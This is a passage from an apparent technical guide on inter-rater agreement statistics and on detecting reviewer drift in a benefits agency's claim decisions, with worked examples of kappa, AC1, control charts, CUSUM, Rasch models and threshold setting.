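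The test works equally well for comparing one reviewer's decisions in January and July. Changed decisions that mostly go the same way are evidence of drift. The test cannot reach the usual 5% significance level with fewer than six changed decisions, however, because even five that all go the same way give p = 0.06.

### When almost every claim gets the same decision

Now suppose the agency repeats the exercise with a type of claim that reviewers seldom hold, and the two reviewers again disagree on 24 of 200 claims.

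| | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 30 | 2 |
| Only the first reviewer holds | 18 | 12 |
| Only the colleague holds | 6 | 12 |
| Both pay | 146 | 174 |
| Percent agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| AC1 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Each reviewer now holds 7% of claims, so two people holding claims at random at that rate would agree on 0.07² + 0.93² = 87% of them. The reviewers agreed on 88%, only one of the 13 percentage points available above chance. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) called such results paradoxes in *High agreement but low Kappa*, and statisticians have argued about them since.

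Those who consider kappa misleading here can point out that in both samples, the outcome for 24 of the 200 claimants depended on which reviewer they happened to get. Gwet gives a starker example, in which two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118 and they disagree about the other seven. They agree 94% of the time, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, which is worse than chance, while AC1 is 0.94. Gwet argues that kappa and pi are wrong to treat every decision as a possible guess, because people who agree this often can hardly be guessing much.

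In Gwet's simulation of a trait that 95% of cases have, kappa came out 32% to 39% below the true reliability when each rater guessed on 5% of cases, while AC1 came out less than 1% below. Other researchers have reported that AC1 also varies less between samples. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, who recommend AC1 when samples are small and one category dominates.

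However, the simulated raters tossed a fair coin when they guessed and were right the rest of the time, and Gwet derived AC1 from a similar model of guessing. A reviewer who has stopped reading files instead pays nearly every claim, because nearly all of them deserve payment. Suppose two reviewers each hold a random 7% of claims without opening any. Their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is 0.85, almost the same as the 0.86 in the second sample. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that AC1's estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 0.5, even if some people classify cases completely at random.

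On the other view, kappa is low in the second sample because the reviewers have shown little ability to pick out the same claims. They both held two claims, when chance alone would have produced about one. The confidence interval for kappa runs from −0.11 to 0.26 (by the longer formula, since the simple one is poor here). Likewise, Gwet's two raters never both classified the same person as lacking the trait, so their data don't show that they could recognise such a person. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, reject the idea that AC1 repairs kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* summarises their point as being that replacing one with the other changes the underlying model.

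The second view is more convincing for the agency. Percent agreement, with no correction for chance, already measures the share of claimants who would get the same decision from either reviewer. But the agency employs reviewers to find the few claims that need holding, and in the second sample AC1 is high even though the two reviewers hardly ever find the same ones.

Kappa has a serious weakness as a measure to track over time, because it depends on the share of claims that are unsound as well as on the reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each decide 94% of claims correctly, whether the claims are sound or unsound, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 89% of claims whatever the case mix. When 15% of claims are unsound, their kappa is 0.64. When that share falls to 5%, kappa drops to 0.39, although neither reviewer has changed. A manager who saw only the kappas would probably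 think the reviewers had drifted.

### A case with 98% of verdicts in one category

Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) ran into the prevalence problem in *TRACE*. They planted faults in records of simulated household tasks, labelled each one, and had three raters mark the labels as correct, incorrect or uncertain without seeing one another's verdicts. Of 470 verdicts, 98.1% were "correct", nine were "uncertain" and none were "incorrect". Raters agreed on 90% to 100% of the records they had in common, while kappa for all three ranged from 0.45 to 1.0 across sessions.

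The researchers treat percent agreement as their main evidence and kappa as a conservative lower bound, and conclude that the labels are reliable. They probably are reliable, since the program that planted each fault also recorded it. But the raters' verdicts are weak evidence of that, because a rater who clicked "correct" every time without looking would have given nearly the same verdicts. To show whether the raters were checking, the study needed to include some deliberately wrong labels. Similarly, an agency whose reviewers confirm 98% of recommendations can't tell from that figure alone whether they are checking them.

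Kappa is zero by construction when one reviewer puts every case in the same class and the other doesn't. This produced kappas of 0.000 in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of public comments about harm from AI. If a reviewer pays every claim and her colleague holds 7%, they agree on 93%, but chance agreement is also 93%, so kappa is zero. That result is correct, because the reviewer who pays everything has shown no ability to tell claims apart. AC1 for the same decisions would be 0.92.

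*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an item on which two raters agreed about all 14 models they scored. Kappa cannot be zero when raters agree perfectly. It is 1 if they used more than one score, and undefined if they gave every model the same score, because the formula then divides zero by zero. The reported zero was presumably a software default. An agency should record an undefined kappa as "not calculable" and look for a sample with more holds in it.

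### Reporting holds and payments separately

Much of the dispute goes away if the agency reports agreement on holds and agreement on payments as two figures. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* recommends this for medical diagnoses, as the most informative summary of a two-by-two table. With a for claims both reviewers hold, d for claims both pay, and b and c for the two kinds of dispute, the formulas are:

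agreement on holds = 2a / (2a + b + c)

agreement on payments = 2d / (2d + b + c)

In the first sample, agreement is 60/84 = 71% on holding a claim and 292/316 = 92% on not holding one. In the second, the percentages are 4/28 = 14% and 348/372 = 94%. A manager can understand these figures without knowing statistics. If one reviewer held a claim, the chance that the other also held it is 71% in the first sample and 14% in the second.

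Neither figure corrects for chance. If each reviewer held a random 7% of claims, they would agree on 7% of holds, so 14% is only slightly better than chance. The figure for holds is also imprecise because it depends on few claims. In the first sample, its margin of error is about 11 points.

In *AnyGroundBench* (2026), an independent annotator repeated the quality checks on a collection of videos, most of which had passed the original checks. The two sets of decisions matched 91% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.879. The paper concludes from this that the checks were highly reliable. But these overall figures don't show how well the checks agreed on rejected videos, which would have been a better test because the purpose of a quality check is to reject bad ones.

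Some authors avoid the problem with a version of kappa that assumes both decisions are equally common. According to *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), this adjusted kappa depends only on percent agreement (Po). For two options it equals 2 × Po − 1, which is 0.76 in both of the agency's samples, so it provides no information beyond the 88% agreement.

Breaking results down by type of case matters for a similar reason, because agreement can be high overall but low for one type. In *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research*, Guérin, Gabriels and colleagues (2018) had people code videos of children with animals. In a study of horse riding, the overall kappa between two coders was 0.81, but for interactions with animals and objects it was 0.16. The researchers had filmed these children only before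 and after their sessions, so the videos showed few such interactions, and the low kappa may be due more to their rarity than to poor coding.

Pooling groups of claims can also produce a high kappa when reviewers agree no more than chance would predict within each group. Suppose half of the agency's claims lack a payslip. Two reviewers each hold 90% of those and 10% of the rest, choosing independently and at random within each group. Kappa is 0 in each group but 0.64 for all the claims together, the same as in the first sample. The reviewers agree only that missing payslips are suspicious. That agreement has some value, but it can't explain to a claimant who supplied a payslip why her claim was among the 10% held.

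### Six reviewers and missing decisions

When all six reviewers decide the same claims, the usual method is to compare decisions within each of the 15 possible pairs of reviewers. If four reviewers hold a claim and two pay it, six pairs agree on holding and one agrees on paying, so agreement on that claim is 7/15, or 47%. Fleiss' kappa averages this figure over all claims to get Po, and uses the team's pooled hold rate to get Pe, as Scott's pi does for two reviewers.

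Because a team average can hide one reviewer's shift, the agency should also list each reviewer's hold rate on the shared claims and her agreement with each colleague. It should expect some false alarms, because testing at the 5% level whether disagreements lean one way in each of the 15 pairs could quite often turn up a "significant" difference even if all six reviewers apply the same standard. A simple remedy is to divide the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0033. The 18 to 6 split (p = 0.023) would then no longer count as strong evidence if the agency had picked it out of 15 pairs, but it would still be a good reason to collect more claims from that pair.

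Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of decisions on every claim, as James notes, and holidays and sick leave soon make that impossible. Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing decisions. It excludes claims that only one person decided, since there is nothing to compare. For each remaining claim, it counts the ordered pairs of decisions that differ and divides by one less than the number of decisions on that claim. A claim with two holds and one payment has four such pairs and contributes 4/2 = 2. Do is the sum of these contributions divided by the total number of decisions on the remaining claims. In the first sample, each of the 24 disputes contributes 2, so Do is 48/400, the same 12% as before.

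Alpha can be calculated with any pattern of missing ratings, but the result can mislead if the claims affect which ratings are missing. If reviewers skip difficult repeats when they are busy, alpha describes mostly easy claims and will be too high. The agency should therefore record which repeats each reviewer skipped.

### Grades and scores

Many decisions have more than two outcomes. Suppose the agency lets reviewers pay a claim, pay it and ask for a document, hold it, or refer it for a fraud investigation, and numbers these 0 to 3. Ordinary kappa treats a difference between "pay" and "refer" as no worse than one between "hold" and "refer". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The common quadratic weights, which *PrivDev* (2026) uses in a study of privacy labels for software, are:

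credit = 1 − (difference between the two grades / largest possible difference)²

On this scale, the credit for a one-grade difference is 1 − (1/3)² = 0.89, for two grades it is 0.56, and for three it is 0. Po and Pe become average credits, and the rest of the formula stays the same. AC2 is AC1 with the same weights. In *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, Cicchetti and Fleiss found by simulation that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of grades. Weighting does not remove the prevalence problem. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports that weighted kappa became unstable where one grade dominated, and explains that it can turn negative.

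Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which can hide the drift that a check is meant to detect. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, two raters scored 20 AI models in a trial round, and their weighted kappa for ease of access was 0.912. All their disagreements were between levels 2 and 3, and the paper describes them as minor calibration differences. But this pattern is what one would expect if the two raters put the boundary between those levels in different places. At the agency, a disagreement between "pay and ask for a document" and "hold" would earn 0.89 of full credit, even though the claimant gets her rent only under the first decision.

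If reviewers give scores, the agency can use an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between claims. Suppose two reviewers rate how suspicious five claims look, out of 10. The first gives 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the second gives 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, which is 2 points higher on every claim. An ordinary correlation, the statistic Barwick and colleagues used, ignores this constant difference and is a perfect 1. Yet if the agency held every claim with a score of 7 or more, the first reviewer's scores would lead it to hold one claim and the second's would lead it to hold three.

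Some versions of the intraclass correlation detect the difference and others do not. In this example, the variance between claims is 5, the variance between the reviewers' averages is 2, and nothing is left over. The version for absolute agreement, which James lists as ICC(2,1), includes the reviewers in the total:

5 / (5 + 2 + 0) = 0.71

The consistency version, ICC(3,1), leaves out differences in average severity between reviewers. With a variance of 5 between cases and a residual variance of 0, it gives 5 / (5 + 0) = 1. An agency that looks for drift in severity needs the absolute-agreement version instead. It should also state which version it used, because published reports often label it only "ICC".

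Even the right version of the coefficient depends on how much the sampled claims vary. If the variance between the five claims had been only 1, the same two-point difference between the reviewers would have reduced the coefficient to 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33. The agency should therefore also report the average difference between the reviewers, which is two points here however much the claims vary. Its sign shows which reviewer is harsher.

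## Telling reviewer drift from changes in the cases, the rules or the system

Suppose one reviewer at the benefits agency held 20% of her claims in January and 26% in October. She may have lowered her threshold for holding a claim, but her hold rate also depends on the claims she receives, the rule she applies and the system's recommendations, and any of these may have changed since January.

| What may have changed | What the agency would expect to see | How to check |
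|---|---|---|
| The cases | More claims of the types she has always held often | Compare hold rates within each type |
| The rule | A jump on the date of the change, only in claims it covers | Leave out claims that the two versions would decide differently |
| The system's model | A jump on the date of the update, for every reviewer | Run the old version on October's claims |
| Which outputs go to people | A larger or smaller queue, for every reviewer | Count the claims that the system settles alone |
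| The reviewer | More holds among equivalent claims | Have her re-score some of January's claims blind |

If the agency changed neither the rule nor the model in the month when the rate rose, they are unlikely causes. Agencies often change both on the same day, though, and then dates can't be used to separate their effects.

### More high-risk claims

In January, a quarter of the reviewer's claims were high-risk. She held 50% of those and 10% of the low-risk ones:

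0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

By October, high-risk claims make up 40% of her work. She still holds 50% of them and 10% of the rest:

0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 10% = 26%

The case mix explains the whole rise, and there is no sign of drift.

Standardisation removes the effect of the mix by applying October's hold rate for each type of claim to January's mix. This reviewer's standardised rate for October is 20%, the same as in January. A colleague who started with the same rates and had the same mix in October held 88 of her 160 high-risk claims and 36 of her 240 low-risk ones, or 31% overall. Her standardised rate is 0.25 × 55% + 0.75 × 15% = 25%. Six points of her 11-point rise come from the change in the mix, and five come from a change in how she decides.

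Standardisation can also reveal drift that does not show in the overall rate. If the high-risk share had fallen to 15% while a reviewer began to hold 60% of high-risk claims and 13% of low-risk ones, her overall rate would still be 20%, but her standardised rate would be about 25%.

When a reviewer becomes stricter with one type of claim and more lenient with another, the chosen mix of claims can determine whether her standardised rate rises or falls. Suppose her rate goes from 50% to 60% on high-risk claims and from 10% to 8% on low-risk ones. If 25% of the claims in the mix are high-risk, her standardised rate rises from 20% to 21%. If only 10% are, it falls from 14% to about 13%. The agency should therefore look at the rate for each type as well as the standardised total.

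The types have to mean the same thing in both months. Claims can be grouped by the size of the income gap, but they can be grouped by the system's risk score only if the same version of the system produced the scores in both months. The types also need to be narrow, because the high-risk claims of October may have larger gaps than those of January, and a reviewer with a fixed boundary would then hold more of them.

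Differences between cases can matter far more than differences between the people who judge them. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) analyses 644,670 scores that 1,329 markers of American school tests gave to answers experts had already scored. The testing company had mixed these answers into the markers' live work. Differences between answers accounted for 22% of the variation in how far a score was from the expert's, and differences between markers accounted for 3%. Most of the rest was unexplained. If benefit claims are similar, a reviewer who receives harder files could easily look like a worse reviewer.

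### An update, or a different queue

An update to the system can produce the same six-point rise. Suppose the reviewer holds 80% of the claims the system recommends holding and 5% of those it recommends paying. When the system recommends holding 20% of claims, she holds 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 5% = 20% of all claims. If the updated system recommends holding 28%, she holds 26% at the same rates.

She confirms each type of recommendation exactly as often as before, but she may still have drifted. If the case for a hold is weaker in the additional claims the system recommends holding, a reviewer whose boundary hadn't moved would confirm a smaller share of hold recommendations. The agency can run the old version on October's claims and look only at those where both versions make the same recommendation. If she holds a larger share of these than she did of similar claims in January, the update is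 probably not the whole explanation.

A system that uses a language model can also give different answers to the same input without an update. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. In five runs with the same instructions and settings, the assigned topic changed at least once for 5.4% of the questions.

Yorke also compared eight setups of the model, which differed in details such as the instructions and the answer format. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that sent every output with a score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of outputs under one setup and 41.0% under another. Part of this range comes from how Yorke extracted the scores. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the score could come from a point before the final answer. Also, no one reviewed the flagged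 outputs. Still, the result shows that a technician who rewrites a prompt could greatly change how many outputs reach reviewers, and which ones, with little effect on the system's accuracy.

At the agency, such a change could raise the hold rate by itself. Suppose the system starts to pay the clearest quarter of claims without review. A reviewer who used to see 400 claims a month and hold 80 of them (20%) would now see 300 and hold the same 80 (27%).

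Standardising by risk would not fully correct this. If the 100 missing claims were all low-risk ones that she would have paid, she now holds 30 of 200 low-risk claims instead of 30 of 300. Her rate for that type rises from 10% to 15%, and her standardised rate from 20% to 24%, although she has not changed any decisions. The agency should instead apply the new routing rule to January's claims, drop those that would no longer reach a person, and compare the rest with October's.

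### Random assignment and specialists

A reviewer can be compared with colleagues without a list of risk factors. If the agency assigns claims at random, all six reviewers receive similar claims on average, even in details that nobody records. A new rule or model also reaches all of them at the same time. A rise of about six points in every reviewer's rate therefore comes from something they share, but if one reviewer reaches 26% while the other five stay at 20%, the likely cause is that reviewer.

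Chance still produces some differences. If two reviewers each handle 400 claims a month and both have a true hold rate of 20%, their observed rates will differ by more than 5.5 percentage points in about one month in 20.

Random assignment makes reviewers comparable within a month, but it doesn't make October's claims comparable with January's. When all six rates rise together, the claims may have become worse or the whole team may have become stricter.

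An assignment system can also be less random than it looks. Giving the next claim to the next free reviewer works well if nobody can skip a file. But if reviewers can pass difficult claims to a patient colleague, her hold rate will reflect the difficulty of the claims she receives. The agency can test for this as the researchers did with the Houston judges, by training a program to guess from the facts of a claim who decided it. With six reviewers, equal workloads and random assignment, the program should be right about one time in six.

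Some agencies have good reasons to give reviewers different types of cases. Suppose one reviewer handles all claims from the self-employed and holds 35% of them. That figure alone cannot show whether she is strict or whether more of these claims deserve a hold. The agency can compare it with her past hold rate for the same type of claim, but that would show only whether her rate had changed.

It could also draw 10% of each reviewer's claims at random from a common pool. Each reviewer would then decide 40 of these claims a month, or 240 in six months, which is enough to estimate her hold rate to within about five percentage points. However, a specialist may judge ordinary claims differently from those in her own field. A better check on her work in that field is to have a second person with the same training decide some of her claims blind.

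### Control charts

A manager who looks at six hold rates every month will nearly always find that some have risen. A control chart, which factories have long used to monitor production, helps separate real changes from chance variation. It shows each month's rate against a fixed baseline, with limits above and below it.

The limits depend on sigma, the standard deviation that chance would produce if the reviewer's true rate stayed the same. With a baseline of 20% and 400 claims a month:

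σ = √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 0.02

The three-sigma limits are therefore 14% and 26%. The reviewer in the opening example is exactly on the upper limit. A part-time colleague who reviews 100 claims a month has a sigma of four points, so her limits are 8% and 32%.

Six reviewers produce 72 monthly rates a year. If none of the reviewers changes, about 0.27% of those rates should fall outside the three-sigma limits by chance, or about 0.2 false alarms a year. Two-sigma limits, 16% and 24%, would produce about 3.3, so an agency that questioned a reviewer after every alarm would do so about three times a year even though no reviewer had changed.

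However, the wider limits miss moderate changes. A reviewer whose true rate has moved from 20% to 23% will exceed 26% in only about one month in 13.

The chart doesn't show why a rate has moved, so the agency should plot standardised rates where it can. It should also keep the baseline fixed until it knows that the rule, the model or the routing has changed. If it recalculates the baseline every month from recent decisions, a slow drift will raise the baseline too and may never cross a limit.

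### Adding up small changes

Slow drift leaves a run of months slightly above the baseline, none of them alarming alone. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds these small excesses together. To detect a lasting rise of about two points, the agency would first allow for half of that, so it counts only the excess over 21%:

new sum = old sum + this month's hold rate − 21

The sum resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero, so a few lenient months in spring cannot offset strict ones in autumn. The agency investigates when the sum exceeds 8, which is four standard deviations.

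| Month | Hold rate | Difference from 21 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | −1 | 0 |
| February | 22% | +1 | 1 |
| March | 21% | 0 | 1 |
| April | 23% | +2 | 3 |
| May | 22% | +1 | 4 |
| June | 24% | +3 | 7 |
| July | 23% | +2 | 9 |
| August | 25% | +4 | 13 |

The sum passes 8 in July, although no single month is outside the three-sigma limits. The sum was last at zero in January, so the rise probably began around February, and the agency can look for a cause around that time.

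A second sum, which adds up shortfalls below 19%, detects growing leniency. For six reviewers who do not change, the two sums together would give about 0.4 false alarms a year. After a lasting rise from 20% to 22%, the CUSUM takes about eight months on average to raise an alarm, while the three-sigma chart takes about three years. The three-sigma chart is still useful for a sudden large jump, which it can show in the first month.

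### The many-facet Rasch model

When several people judge overlapping sets of cases, a statistical model can estimate how strict each person is while allowing for the cases. The one that exam researchers use most is the many-facet Rasch model, which extends a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Thomas Eckes's chapter in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) sets it out for essays:

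ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − β − α − τₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that an essay receives mark k instead of the mark just below it. On the right:

- θ is the writer's proficiency.
- β is the difficulty of the criterion, such as the quality of the language.
- α is the marker's severity.
- τₖ is how hard it is to get mark k instead of the one below.

All four are in logits, the units of log odds. If the right side is 0, the two marks are equally likely. If it is 1, the higher mark has a 73% chance of being given rather than the lower one, and a marker one logit more severe would bring that back to 50%.

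Eckes applied the model to 18 people who marked a test of German for foreign learners. Despite extensive training, the strictest and most lenient markers were 4.64 logits apart. If an essay had a 50% chance of getting the higher of two marks from the strictest marker, it would have had a 99% chance of getting it from the most lenient.

Giving each marker a single severity is still a simplification. When Eckes checked the 54 combinations of marker and criterion, 10 differed clearly from the model's predictions, compared with about three expected by chance. Many of these markers were harsh on one criterion and easier on another, just as a reviewer might be harsh on income gaps and easier on changes of address.

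### Letting severity vary by month

The basic model has no place for drift, because α stays the same throughout. One remedy is to add a term for the date. The Council of Europe chapter points out that this lets the average mark change over time but still treats each marker's severity as fixed. To find the individuals who drift, an analyst also needs a term for each combination of marker and period:

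ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − β − α − γₜ − φₜ − τₖ

Here γₜ is the change in period t that all markers share, and φₜ is one marker's departure from it.

The agency's decisions have only two outcomes, so it needs no series of steps between marks. One person normally decides each claim, so there is also too little information to estimate a separate θ for every file. The agency can use the recorded facts instead. The result is a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, with an effect for each reviewer in each month:

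ln(P(hold) / P(pay)) = −2.2 + 2.2 × (1 if high-risk, otherwise 0) + s

The severity s has a plus sign because a stricter reviewer holds more claims, whereas a stricter marker gives lower marks. With s = 0, the formula gives the January rates of 10% for low-risk claims and 50% for high-risk ones. If s rises to 0.4 by October, the rates become 14% and 60%. With 400 claims, the standard error of s is about 0.13, so a shift of 0.1 could easily be due to chance, but a shift of 0.4 is hard to attribute to chance.

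A month with few claims gives a much less reliable estimate of a reviewer's severity. Analysts can improve the estimate by assuming that her severity is probably close to last month's. They model it as last month's value plus a random change, and estimate how large her monthly changes usually are. Suppose last month's severity was 0, with a standard error of 0.1, and her monthly changes have a standard deviation of 0.2. This month's claims alone give an estimate of 0.6. With 400 claims, the model's estimate is 0.45. With 40, it is only 0.14, because so few claims are weak evidence of a sudden jump.

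Linking the months therefore helps most with part-time staff and rare types of claim. The typical size of a reviewer's monthly changes also shows how unstable their standard is. But the method is slow to show a real jump, and an analyst who assumes in advance that changes are tiny may smooth out real drift.

### Changes that a severity term misses

Reviewers can change in more than severity. Myford and Wolfe used a many-facet Rasch approach to detect changes in accuracy and scale use, which a model that allowed only severity to change might have missed.

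Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* that the standard model also treats all raters as equally consistent. Their version multiplies the difference between case and rater by a discrimination term, which measures how sharply the rater responds to real differences between cases. This term can rise or fall smoothly over the sequence of ratings, as it might with practice or fatigue.

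To see why this matters, the agency can set s = 0 in its formula and multiply the right side by 0.8. The reviewer still holds 50% of high-risk claims but holds 15% of low-risk ones instead of 10%. A reviewer who had become more severe by 0.4 would hold 60% of high-risk claims and 14% of low-risk ones. Because the two low-risk rates are nearly the same, the agency could not tell these changes apart from that rate alone.

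Mignemi and colleagues' model also lets the previous case affect the current rating. A £60 gap may look trivial just after a forged payslip but suspicious after a run of clean files. If claims arrive in random order, this effect mostly averages out over a month, though it adds noise to single decisions. The researchers demonstrated the model on ratings of smells, where they knew the order, so it is unclear whether the effect is large enough to matter in claims work.

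More elaborate models do not always find more drift. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* found no overall change in accuracy over time among 1,329 markers, although individuals varied. The study measured how far each mark was from the expert's but ignored the direction, so a marker who moved from slightly lenient to slightly strict could appear unchanged. Team leaders also checked and corrected the markers throughout, which may be why overall accuracy held steady.

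### What no model can separate

The essay model uses only the difference between a writer's proficiency and a marker's severity, θ − α. If every writer's θ and every marker's α were 0.4 higher, the model would predict the same marks. The agency has the same problem when it compares decisions over time. A team that becomes 0.4 logits stricter in October produces the same decisions as an unchanged team whose claims have become 0.4 logits more suspicious.

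Analysts need a convention to separate the reviewers' severity from differences in the claims, and that convention can hide drift. Eckes set the markers' average severity to zero, which is harmless when comparing markers with one another. But if an agency reset the average to zero every month, it would stay at zero however strict the team became, and the agency would attribute the rise in holds to the claims.

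A logistic regression avoids this only by assuming that claims with the same recorded facts are equally suspicious in January and October. If forgers have learned to make payslips match the payroll data, that assumption is false, and refining the model won't fix the problem.

The same ambiguity arises between two offices that never see each other's claims. To resolve it, both offices have to decide some of the same cases, but not every reviewer needs to decide the same ones. If Anna and Beth share 50 claims, and Beth and Carol share another 50, the model can compare Anna with Carol through Beth, though less precisely than if they had shared claims directly. Essays in the AP exam normally have one marker each, so *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* used copies of benchmark essays to connect markers who otherwise had no essays in common. Re-scoring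 an anchor set connects months in the same way, because the files stay the same and only the reviewers can have changed.

Even then, the way the agency selects old claims can make a reviewer appear to have drifted when she hasn't. Take the reviewer who reversed 25% of her holds and about 6% of her payments through ordinary inconsistency. If the agency has her re-score 100 of each, she changes 25 holds to payments and only six payments to holds. She appears much more lenient only because holds make up half of the sample but a fifth of her work.

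Donoghue and Sgammato show that the usual paired tests can err in either direction in samples like this. They recommend comparing the new scores with second scores from the original period, separately for each original score. At the agency, this requires some repeat reviews from January. If the reviewer also reversed 25% of her holds and 6% of her payments when she saw those claims again within a few weeks, October's reversals are not evidence of drift. If by October she reverses only 10% of her holds but 15% of her payments, she has become stricter.

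## Setting agreement thresholds and deciding what follows a breach

Suppose one reviewer's decisions match an expert's on only 84% of re-scored claims, and the benefits agency has ruled out changes in the cases, the rules and the system as the cause. The agency then has to decide whether 84% is low enough to act on. An agreement threshold settles this in advance by setting the level of agreement below which the agency takes a stated action. Without one, a manager who likes the reviewer can easily find a reason to ignore the result.

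### Where the usual cut-offs come from

Many researchers describe their kappas with labels from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduced the labels to keep their wording consistent. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none.

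That example is a reason for caution. Calculated from the counts in the paper, kappa was 0.21 for 149 patients from Winnipeg and 0.30 for 69 from New Orleans. Both values are rated "fair", although the neurologists put more than half of the patients in different classes.

A chapter from AgreeStat, a publisher of books on agreement statistics, defends the scale by arguing that researchers have long found it useful. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* uses a slightly different version that labels 0.61 to 0.80 "good", but adds that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment is used.

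The labels also depend on the statistic. Agreement in the agency's first sample of 200 claims was "substantial" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. A change in the case mix can also move kappa from "substantial" to "fair".

Klaus Krippendorff usually advises relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.8. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, he explains that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely. This is a good reason to set a minimum, but it doesn't establish what the minimum should be. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual for text-coding software, lets the user choose a minimum of 0.667, 0.8 or 0.9.

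At an alpha of 0.8, the agency's reviewers could disagree on about 7% of claims in the first sample, where they held 21% of claims, but on less than 3% in the second, where they held 7%. The cut-offs are also meant for research, where mistakes in coding 1,000 texts may partly cancel out. A claimant gets only one decision, so correct decisions on other claims can't make up for a mistake in it.

Alpha also needs more data than a monthly check of one reviewer can provide. The ATLAS.ti manual suggests a sample large enough to produce at least five chance agreements on each code. If two reviewers each hold 20% of claims, they agree on a hold by chance 4% of the time, so the sample needs 125 claims. If they each hold 7%, it needs about 1,000. Percent agreement is more practical for a monthly check, as long as the agency also checks agreement on holds and payments separately.

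### What experts achieve on the same claims

A better starting point is how often skilled people agree. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, applied this idea to veterans' disability claims in 2005. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* accepts that some variation is inevitable and asks whether it stays within a range that knowledgeable professionals would consider reasonable.

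The agency could have two experts decide the same 200 claims blind. If they agree on 90%, a reviewer as skilled as they are should also agree with either of them about 90% of the time. A 95% threshold would then be too high. If the agency re-scored 50 of her claims each month, she would miss it in 89% of months.

The right agreement threshold also depends on whom the agency compares the reviewer with. Suppose each expert decides 5% of claims wrongly, independently of the others. An equally skilled reviewer would agree with a single expert on about 90% of claims. The majority decision of three experts would be wrong on less than 1% of claims, and the reviewer would agree with it on about 94%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because reviewers and experts tend to make mistakes on the same hard claims.

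If experts agree on only 75% of claims from the self-employed, the agency's rule for those claims is probably unclear. The agency should clarify the rule before judging anyone by it, rather than set a low threshold to match the experts' agreement.

### How often a monthly check gives the wrong answer

Suppose an expert re-scores 50 randomly chosen claims from each reviewer every month, and the agency acts when agreement is below 85%. A reviewer fails if she and the expert disagree on eight or more claims.

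Take a reviewer whose true agreement is 90%, meaning the figure the agency would find if the expert re-scored everything she decided. Her chance of failing in one month is:

P(8 or more disagreements) = 1 − Σ C(50, x) × 0.1ˣ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ˣ, summed over x = 0 to 7, = 0.12

A reviewer who has not drifted but has a 12.2% chance of failing each monthly check has a 79% chance (1 − 0.878¹²) of failing at least once in a year. With six such reviewers, at least one would fail in more than half of all months. If the agency acted on every failure, it would act about nine times a year against reviewers who had not drifted.

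The same rule is good at finding real problems. A reviewer whose true agreement has fallen to 80% fails in 81% of months, and one whose agreement has fallen only to 85% fails in about half.

The agency can reduce the false alarms without re-scoring more claims. It can pool three months of re-scored claims and apply the 85% limit to all 150. Or it can use two limits, treating agreement below 85% as a warning and acting only if agreement falls below 80% or a reviewer gets two warnings in a row. The table compares the rules for a reviewer whose agreement stays at 90% and one whose agreement falls to 80% at the start of a quarter.

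| Rule | Stays at 90%: agency acts at least once in a year | Falls to 80%: agency acts after one month | Falls to 80%: agency acts within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act below 85% each month | 79% | 81% | 99% |
| Pool each quarter, act below 85% | 10% | No result yet | 94% |
| Separate warning and action limits | 22% | 42% | 92% |

Pooling produces the fewest false alarms but the slowest results. If the reviewer's agreement falls in the last month of a quarter, the pooled check has only about a one in four chance of detecting the change, because the two good months mask it. Separate limits are a reasonable compromise for the agency. They remove most of the false alarms, and if a reviewer's agreement falls to 80%, they still have about a four in five chance of detecting it within two months.

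All of these rules take a lot of time to apply. At 14 minutes a claim, re-scoring 50 claims for each of six reviewers takes 70 hours a month, or ten working days.

### What the mistakes cost

The costs of the two possible mistakes can show whether 85% is the right limit. When the expert disagrees with a reviewer on x of 50 claims, the agency can compare how likely that result is if her true agreement is 80% and if it is 90%:

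likelihood ratio = (0.2 / 0.1)ˣ × (0.8 / 0.9)⁵⁰⁻ˣ

The ratio is 0.8 for seven disagreements, 1.8 for eight and 4.1 for nine. The agency should act when

likelihood ratio × prior odds of drift × cost of another month of drift > cost of acting needlessly

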